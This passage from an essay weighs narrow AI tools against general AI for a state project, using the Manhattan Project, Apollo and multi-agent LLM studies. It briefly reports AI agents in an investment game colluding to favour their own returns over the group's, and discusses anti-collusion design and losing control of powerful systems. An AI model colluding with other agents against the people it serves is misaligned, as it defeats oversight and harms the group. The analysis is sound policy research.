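Hanson compares this with Marx and Engels's prediction that one monopolist would take over each industry, and that the monopolists would merge until a few firms ran everything. Economists have since found that making something in-house tends to be better than buying it when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when a useful contract is hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, so most scholars don't expect even unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson thinks the critics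 ignore both this history and the beginner's mistake of assuming that large programs don't need internal structure.

His rule fits the cases well. Separate operators could run the uranium plants because it was easy to state what each plant had to supply to the next. ELDO in effect bought a rocket's stages from three countries as if from independent suppliers, and most of the failures happened where the stages met. A state that followed the rule would keep its AI tools separate wherever it could specify exactly what one had to supply to another.

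Firms are a poor test of whether narrow AI tools could combine in the same way, because every firm consists of people with general intelligence. An engineer at a supplier can phone the customer to say that the specification looks wrong. Hanson's evidence shows that organisations can stay small and specialised when their members have general intelligence, and his critics can accept this. He is more persuasive when he argues against assuming that unified systems always win.

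Hanson also quotes Peter McCluskey, who was only mildly persuaded by Drexler and tried to estimate how much time would be lost by dividing work into parts that people can check. In Drexler's scheme, people would break a goal such as curing cancer into smaller ones and reject any that seemed harmful or too hard to evaluate. McCluskey guessed that this might delay a cure by hours to months compared with using a general agent. He did not think the delay would necessarily tempt people to use the agent, but he found the example unsettling.

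### Drexler's revision

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. After GPT-4 appeared, he returned to the report and admitted that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Language models had shown instead that one general technology could provide many distinct services.

He still thinks the services model fits today's AI quite well. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, which makes the models cheaper and more reliable. General ability therefore makes specialising easier. By June 2025 Drexler was arguing that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role.

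He also came to think that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his earlier argument that combining many different abilities in one system would be too complicated to be worthwhile. General systems that act by themselves might be easier to build than he had expected, and a model that can imitate many kinds of people could readily imitate a dangerous one.

Drexler replied to Soares that the objection confused his model of AI services with a separate argument about collusion, and that neither requires limiting the intelligence of the parts. He relies on collusion being difficult, because the parts would have different knowledge and competing roles, and those acting as critics would not remember earlier exchanges.

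This preserves Drexler's position that no single agent has to be in charge, but it doesn't help a state that wants to do without general AI. A language model that checks welds may well have no goals of its own, but it isn't a narrow tool, because, unlike AlphaFold, it could also draft a budget or write malicious software. Only its instructions and access limit it to welds, and somebody can change those in minutes.

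Drexler's revision answers the objection about human generality well, because a general model in a narrow job might notice trouble outside that job, as Segrè did. This generality supports premise 3, but it also brings back the risks that made the state prefer narrow tools.

### How teams of AI agents perform

Researchers have begun to measure how well language models keep to assigned roles and combine their work. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of AI teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The teams came from seven systems, some of which imitate a company. ChatDev, for example, writes software using agents with roles such as chief executive and product chief. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

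Six experts read about 150 of the records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure. A language model then classified the rest, and its labels mostly agreed with the experts'. About 44% of the failures came from the system's design, such as agents repeating steps or ignoring the task's requirements. Another 32% were breakdowns between agents. In one, an agent did not mention the required username format, the supervising agent did not ask, and the logins kept failing. The remaining 24% were failures to check the work properly. For example, ChatDev produced a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess.

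Agents stepping outside their roles accounted for only 1.5% of the failures. In one such case, ChatDev's product chief ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. The researchers tested two changes that would have been familiar to Apollo's managers. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and in another experiment, adding a check against the overall objective raised it by 15.6%.

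Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not solve these problems, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. They don't prove this, since they used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Many tasks also remained unfinished after their improvements. They studied only teams of agents, so they could not show whether a single agent would have done better.

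### When a team beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together without checking them. In the second, a coordinating agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated with each other, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some discussion between agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget, so it is fairly safe to attribute the differences in results to how the agents were organised.

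The changes in the table are relative to the single agent, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as 80.8%.

| Task | Single agent's score | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Typed computer commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
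| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On average, teams scored 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results differed widely between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third had anything useful to do.

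This supports premise 1 for some goals and undermines it for others. Whether a task can be divided seems to matter more than how hard it is, since Kim and colleagues rated financial analysis and Minecraft planning as about equally complex. They also found that adding agents usually made results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This finding held up best under their stricter statistical tests. If it holds for newer models, a team will lose its advantage on any given task as the models improve, though harder tasks may then come within reach.

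Giving teams and single agents equal computing budgets probably makes teams look less useful than they would be to a state. Teams use some of their computing on messages between agents, while a single agent spends that computing on the problem, and a government that cared about the result could pay for more. On tasks like the Minecraft wall, though, most of the extra computing would go to unnecessary messages.

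Teams whose agents did not check each other did worst overall. The researchers estimate that errors in these teams multiplied by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

### What goes wrong between agents

Much of the trouble in combining narrow AI tools resembles the interface problems of the rocket programmes, such as when Europa's German and Italian engineers used rings of different diameters. *The Specification Gap* (2026) reports an experiment on 50 programming tasks, in which either one agent wrote a program or two agents each wrote part of it. One of the two agents preferred to organise data in lists and the other in dictionaries. Splitting the work lowered the score by 15.7 percentage points, even when both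 agents saw the same starting code and were told to preserve it. Hiding that code from a single agent lowered the score by less, about 11 points.

Letting agents talk is not enough to solve this. In *CooperBench* (2026), which covers five models, agents that shared their plans often failed to follow them or misjudged what their partners were doing. Discussion can also make the result worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one forecasting exercise in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, and another in which agents later in a chain reached a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier evidence was sound. People make such mistakes too, as when Apollo 13's managers all accepted the same wrong explanation for the faulty oxygen tank.

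The studies disagree about how much the coordinator matters. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), each specialist agent held documents that the lead agent could not see. Teams did better when the lead contacted every specialist, but the advantage shrank in comparisons between teams whose leads used the same software. In larger teams, the lead more often submitted its answer before a specialist had replied. Kim and colleagues found that strong specialists under a weak coordinator did better than weak specialists under a strong one. The tasks may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues used web research, in which no specialist held private information, so a poor coordinator could do less damage.

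The same organisation chart can also divide work differently depending on which models fill it. *OrgAgent* (2026) gave several models the same company-like hierarchy for answering questions. GPT-5 mini assigned the first draft to the subject specialist 87.5% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B usually assigned it to the reasoning specialist. A state that replaced one model with another might therefore change who does which work without intending to.

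Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, are both more optimistic and more worried about what such teams could achieve. They argue that general AI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of them general, that pass each task to whichever agent does it best. They think software has advantages over human organisations because agents can exchange information very quickly and a coordinator can deal with each of them directly, without layers of management.

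No experiment supports their argument, and the measurements of coordination so far count against it. Kim and colleagues found that a single agent needed about 7 rounds of reasoning per task, and they project that ten agents would need about 157. Nobody knows whether better methods of communication would lower that number. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network can be recognised as a patchwork if it routinely solves problems in many fields that no member can solve alone. By that test, success in financial analysis is far from general intelligence. If a state's portfolio passed the test, the state would have built the general system it meant to avoid, and might not notice at first.

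### What nobody has tested

Almost all the agents in these experiments are general language models in narrow roles. Kim and colleagues note that their agents differ only in size and in the instructions that give them a role. So the experiments test Drexler's revised scheme and provide little evidence about a portfolio of tools like AlphaFold.

The closest existing design is probably HuggingGPT, which *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes. A language model breaks a request into smaller tasks and sends each to a specialist model, such as one that recognises images or speech. The specialists can be narrow, but the integrator is a general model, so a government that ruled out general models would need a person to do the integrating. The review also warns that one specialist's error can spread when another specialist uses its output.

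It is unclear whether fixed tools would do better or worse than the agents in these studies. The tools could not ask for clarification, which the agents could do but often didn't. But a tool with fixed inputs and outputs can't depart from its task or break a promise. In an investment game in *CollabSim* (2026), agents agreed with each other to favour their own returns over the group's. A program that only predicts protein shapes would never face that choice.

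The teams were also tiny compared with any megaproject, and all their work was on computers. Simply adding agents would not make the tests more realistic. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes teams of up to eight agents on tasks with four parts. Half of the largest team had nothing to do, so the experiment can't show how coordination scales with team size.

A better test would be to give the same engineering problem to a group of human specialists, a team of general agents, and a set of fixed tools with human integrators. The researchers would plant a fault that crosses two specialities and is not mentioned in any of the instructions, then record which groups found it and how long each took. They would have to repeat this with many faults, because a single success could be luck.

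### A fault nobody foresaw

An invented example shows what such a test might reveal. Suppose a government builds a factory that makes a drug by growing microbes in very deep tanks. A small pilot tank worked perfectly, but in the first full-size tank, output starts to fall on the third day. When the operators replace half the liquid, output recovers for two days and then falls again.

The cause is carbon dioxide, which the microbes give off. It escapes easily from a shallow tank, but in a deep one the weight of the liquid keeps more of it dissolved, and the dissolved gas slows the microbes' growth. As with the xenon at Hanford, the process is inhibited by its own byproduct, and the problem appears only at full scale.

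With human specialists, the solution might come from a conversation. An operator tells a biologist that output recovers each time by the same amount. The biologist has been looking for an infection, but she would expect one to get worse each time, so she starts to suspect something the microbes produce. She mentions this to an engineer, who remembers that gases stay dissolved under pressure. They measure the carbon dioxide, and the engineer designs stronger air pumps to drive it out.

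Now suppose the factory has four fixed tools, each better than any person at its own job. One watches the sensors and detects the fall in output within minutes. Another predicts growth from temperature, food and oxygen. Because carbon dioxide is not among its inputs, it predicts healthy growth, and the best advice it can produce is to add food. A third models the flow of liquid and gas, and could calculate the build-up of gas almost immediately, but only if somebody asked it to. The last designs pumps, but somebody has to specify what the pumps are for.

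The human integrators therefore have to notice that the growth tool's prediction is wrong, guess that it leaves something out, and ask the flow tool the right question. How long this takes depends on what they know. The day counts below are invented.

| Stage | Human specialists | Tools, with integrators who know biology | Tools, with integrators who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
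| Find the cause | 14 | 10 | 60 |
| Design the repair | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Install the pumps | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 42 | 92 |

With knowledgeable integrators, the tools save 23 days, nearly all in designing the pumps. Without those integrators, the factory loses 27 days compared with having no tools. A government could easily end up in the last column if it stopped employing biologists because the growth tool predicted growth better than they did.

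A general language model might do even better by suggesting carbon dioxide on the first afternoon, because engineers have written about such problems in large tanks. But the government would then be relying on the kind of system it had decided not to use, and the model would have less of an advantage if nobody had described the effect. Installing the pumps takes 30 days in every version. The government could avoid most of that delay by starting with larger pumps than the calculations called for, just as DuPont built Hanford with extra tubes.

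## What the programmes suggest about a state's lead and the checks on its power

A government that gets its tools to work together may still gain little over other governments. Apollo won the United States prestige, but it is hard to name a state that gave way to an American demand because Americans could reach the Moon. The rockets that threatened rivals were missiles such as Atlas and Polaris. The Manhattan Project is a better case for judging what a lead gives a state, because only the United States had atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

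### Four years as the only nuclear power

Figures in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter by the political scientist Paul Avey, show that the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked from outside.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

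Using the bombs was difficult too. Until mid-1948 the Air Force had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry them, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare two a day. At that rate, preparing the 50 bombs available in 1948 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit the target. Half the drops would have landed more than 10,100 feet from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy it.

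The Soviet army was much stronger in Europe. American planners thought it could overrun the continent in about six months, and they expected their own troops to retreat first, with a slow bombing campaign to follow. The bomb therefore made up for American weakness on the ground as much as it gave the United States an advantage.

President Truman also limited what the armed forces could do with the atomic bomb. He kept the weapons out of military hands in peacetime, and few officials knew how many there were. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes this in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). According to a review on the website of the Society for U.S. Intellectual History, he thinks Truman's control helped to prevent further use of the bomb and establish a norm against using it. But in September 1948 Truman approved a policy of being ready to use it, and he told his defence secretary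 that he would if he had to. Some American leaders also considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The historian Gentile writes that they were often cryptic about it because attacking first offended a strong American ideal.

Avey thinks the monopoly still gave the United States some leverage. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Iran in 1946 and dropped its demands on Turkey after the West resisted. In June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, but it did not seriously interfere with the aircraft supplying the city, though even jamming radar would have badly disrupted the airlift. It eventually lifted the blockade without stopping the creation of a West German state. Avey attributes part of this caution to fear of the bomb, but concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other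 reasons to avoid a war, including an economy still recovering from the last one, and the monopoly did not deter him from starting the blockade.

Historians also disagree about what American leaders wanted from the bomb. Gar Alperovitz argued that Truman used it on Japan partly to influence Soviet policy. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls this overstated and says historians now agree that Truman was thinking mainly about ending the war. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) says that neither theories nor histories have fully explained important American choices about nuclear weapons since 1945. So it is plausible that the monopoly restrained Stalin, but nobody can say by how much.

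The American monopoly on the bomb also gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry. Stalin ordered a crash programme as soon as the war ended, telling his scientists that the bomb "will remove the great danger from us".

### How long people expected the lead to last

Leading states may also misjudge how long they will stay ahead. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb.

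| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | Five years |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

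All of these dates were too late, and Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to be further off. Groves knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought the Soviet economy too damaged to build the necessary industry. These obstacles were real, but uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it, and Stalin could force a ruined country to put the bomb first. Groves also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his own project, although he knew more about them than most forecasters did.

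A government with the best AI tools could make a similar mistake, since it would know much more about how hard its own work had been than about its rival's. It might not even notice when its lead ended. American and British aircraft detected the 1949 test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials still refused to believe it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that no such sign is likely to mark the arrival of a superintelligence. A rival catching up through a collection of narrow tools would be even harder to detect.

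### Proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that states with it would dominate states without it. If he is right, coming second would endanger a country's security.

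CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes that the Army again become the country's main integrator of science and defence. That was Groves's role more than the Army's, since most of the service only built, supplied and guarded the sites.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. He thinks it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or one company, and that access to advanced chips would persuade others to join. The Europa rocket shows a risk of such partnerships, because nobody could make its stages fit together while the member states were protecting their own interests. But Belfield wants the United States to lead, as France led Ariane.

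Apollo appeals to people who dislike the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that a secret military programme would make the public distrust AI and concentrate power in a few hands. They also argue that it would start a race that China might win, because China is good at building power stations and data centres quickly. They see general AI as a technology with many uses, which most helps the country that applies it most widely, rather than as a "wonder weapon". Their programme would spread AI through schools, health care and small businesses, and fund safety research, shared data, new energy supplies and careful diplomacy with China.

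Openness would probably help with public trust. But Apollo worked towards a single event by a fixed date, and Chessen and Martell's list has no such event. Their programme would be more like the Genesis Mission, and it would be just as hard to show whether it had worked. Apollo was also less open than they suggest, since Congress learned of the Phillips report only after the fire.

### Whether a race defeats itself

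Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would let one state overpower another, and try to show that it counts against racing to build it. If the premise is true, rivals have good reason to sabotage or attack a government's project before it finishes. The government can avoid this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, if it can hide the project, or if the rivals think they can win. They consider secrecy probably impossible at the scale required, and if rivals think they can win, the government might lose the race.

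They add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and competition leaves less time to make the system safe. If the state kept control, the few people directing the system might have too much power at home for democracy to survive.

Because of these dangers, they describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Each state prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Invented scores can illustrate the difference, with a higher score being better for the state choosing.

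| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, in either dilemma | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 6 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so a state should hold back if *p* is above one third. But if being left behind is a disaster, scoring −10 instead of 0, *p* must be above three quarters. Inspections could raise *p*, which is why Katzke and Futerman want states to agree on ways to verify that nobody is building a superintelligence.

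The argument depends on the scores, and a government that expects to keep control of its system and survive any attack would score racing alone above 10. The American atomic monopoly also shows that a lead can be much less decisive than either side fears. But the monopoly ended without a war partly because the Soviet Union had no means of stopping the American project, and China has far more ways to disrupt a modern American project.

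Katzke and Futerman say little about narrow tools, but they think it plausible that several superhuman narrow systems could bring economic benefits similar to those of general AI. These systems would make a state richer over many years without suddenly disarming its rivals, so rivals would have less reason to attack. But inspectors would find such a programme harder to check, because a set of tools for designing drugs, chips and aircraft would look much like ordinary industry, whereas Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand apart from it.

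Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear comparisons have dominated the debate about AI, and notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She finds one comparison useful, between the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few AI companies, whose decisions could also harm millions of people. The harm from AI usually comes later, when somebody misuses a model that a company has released, but both arrangements depend heavily on one person's judgement. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

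### What would be different about a portfolio of tools

The reasons the atomic monopoly did not bring dominance apply only partly to software. Bombs were scarce because fissile material was scarce, but a state can copy a program thousands of times at little cost if it has the computers to run it. The difficulty of delivery would depend on the software's use. A design for a better missile or vaccine would still have to go through factories and tests, as the crash programmes did, while a tool that breaks into computer networks might need neither. Truman's restraint was a political choice, and nothing technical would force a later president to make the same one.

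Rivals can also reduce a state's lead by copying its work. Soviet spies supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Somebody who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished tool. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level would stop most criminal groups but not a determined state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites another RAND finding, that companies may be unable to keep out such states without government help.

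A rival that steals an AI model still needs chips to run it. Belfield reports that only one to three companies supply many of the steps in making advanced chips, while each type of nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Controlling chips might therefore work better than controlling uranium did, though it would work best against large general models. Training AlphaFold took a tiny fraction of the computation that GPT-4 needed, and a rival could run a stolen tool of that kind on modest equipment. It could not so easily steal the organisation that uses such tools, including the engineers who know when a tool's answer is wrong.

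Governments owned the bomb and the lunar spacecraft, though private contractors built them. Private companies own the leading AI models and want to sell them widely. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives this as one reason it would be hard to stop the models spreading. The article adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI increases by degrees. A rival with tools 90% as good might get most of the benefit.

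Companies now also pay for the work. Chessen and Martell estimate that each of the old programmes cost about 0.4% of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. American technology companies already spend a larger share than that on data centres and chips. Belfield wanted governments involved partly because he expected frontier models to become too expensive for almost any company by 2030, but so far the largest firms have been able to pay for them. A state that wanted its own project would probably have to buy from these firms or take control of them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, a law that can oblige companies to accept government contracts, might allow much of this, though lawyers disagree. Operation Warp Speed used priority ratings to put its supply orders first, which is a far smaller demand than taking over a company's research.

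### How many people have to cooperate

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each needed well over 100,000 workers, along with large companies and money from Congress. Needing so many people may limit a state's power, because a government can't build a weapon if enough of them refuse. A set of tools that let a few hundred people do the same work might remove that check.

The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that workers or legislators can check a state's power. Most of its workers did not know what they were making, and neither did most of the members of Congress who voted for its budget. Workers left in large numbers, but Groves could replace them. The few scientists who objected on principle did not change how the government used the bomb.

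People had more influence when they were hard to replace and knew what they were working on. Groves dropped his plan to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform because many of the people Oppenheimer wanted would not have come. In the Soviet Union, Glushko's refusal to build the N1's engines left Korolev with an inexperienced supplier. These people could change the terms of the work or damage it, but none of them got a government to abandon its goal.

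The number of people who understand a project matters more for exposing abuses of power than the number who work on it. Suppose each person who knows about a secret abuse has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10% with 10 such people, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500. By this measure, a project with 125,000 workers, of whom 100 understand it, is no safer than a project with 100 workers who all understand it. In reality the chances aren't independent, because the same loyalty or fear of prison affects everyone.

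Narrow tools would make the problem worse because they can't refuse an order or call a journalist, and because they would replace the kind of specialists who had some bargaining power. How much this matters depends on the goal. Most of the Manhattan Project's money was spent on factories, and a state that wanted to build something comparable would still need builders and operators. Watching a population, breaking into computers and producing propaganda need very little construction, so a small group with good tools could do them almost alone.

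Relying on private companies removes another check. Congress could have refused to pay for Apollo, but it has no vote on what a company spends on its own data centres. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* contrasts the Manhattan Project, which built a government-owned bomb during a war Congress had declared, with the Genesis Mission, which works through private partners on terms still to be settled. The contrast makes the Manhattan Project look a little more accountable than it was, since most members of Congress did not know about the bomb.

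### Safeguards for a central project

The successful programmes all gave somebody authority over the parts that had to fit together. A project that copied them would put one person or body in charge of all its AI tools, which would make the tools useful but also easier to abuse. Truman's policy suggests that separating the power to build from the power to use could reduce this danger. Groves's engineers made the bombs, but after the war civilians held them, and the armed forces could not simply take them.

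Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a central project, but she proposes seven safeguards in case it does. The comparisons with earlier programmes in this table are not hers.

| Safeguard | Nearest precedent | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports of danger and a protected way to dissent | Von Braun's weekly notes from people two levels below him | They got past the managers in between, but didn't protect anyone who opposed the project itself |
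| Agreed thresholds for a pause | Groves's shutdown of Y-12 and NASA's delay after the fire | Both came after something had already failed |
| A board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project | Low's Configuration Control Board | It refused 21% of changes, but the programme's own manager chaired it |
| Internal audit and a separate team to estimate risks | NASA's flight safety office | It was independent of the programme office, but NASA set it up only after the fire |
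| A division that follows rivals' progress | Forecasts of the Soviet bomb | Almost all of them were too late |
| Technology for verifying international agreements | Aircraft that detected the 1949 Soviet test | They worked, but an AI system leaves no fallout |
| Limits on research done by AI | None | |

Reporting is probably the easiest to improve. Hastings-Woodhouse's model is CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative who speaks for objectors and keeps their names secret. Such a channel would have got Szilard's petition to Truman before Hiroshima, though he might have ignored it.

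A pause is harder to arrange. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to stay willing to abandon its goal if the goal cannot be reached safely. NASA stopped flying crews for 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire, but it never considered giving up the Moon landing, and Groves was under pressure to finish the bomb. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason for starting the Manhattan Project, yet when that fear faded at the end of 1944, only Rotblat left. By then the project had enormous factories, and the bomb could be used against Japan. An AI project that began as a race with China might similarly continue for new reasons if China dropped out.

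The proposed board would need a law giving it authority over a president's own project. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put atomic weapons under a civilian commission. Congress passed it only after Hiroshima had made the project public, and the secrecy continued under the commission. In a 1949 speech quoted in FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's main author, complained that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. A board of experts could check a secret AI project better than McMahon could check the commission, but only if its members could see everything the project was doing.
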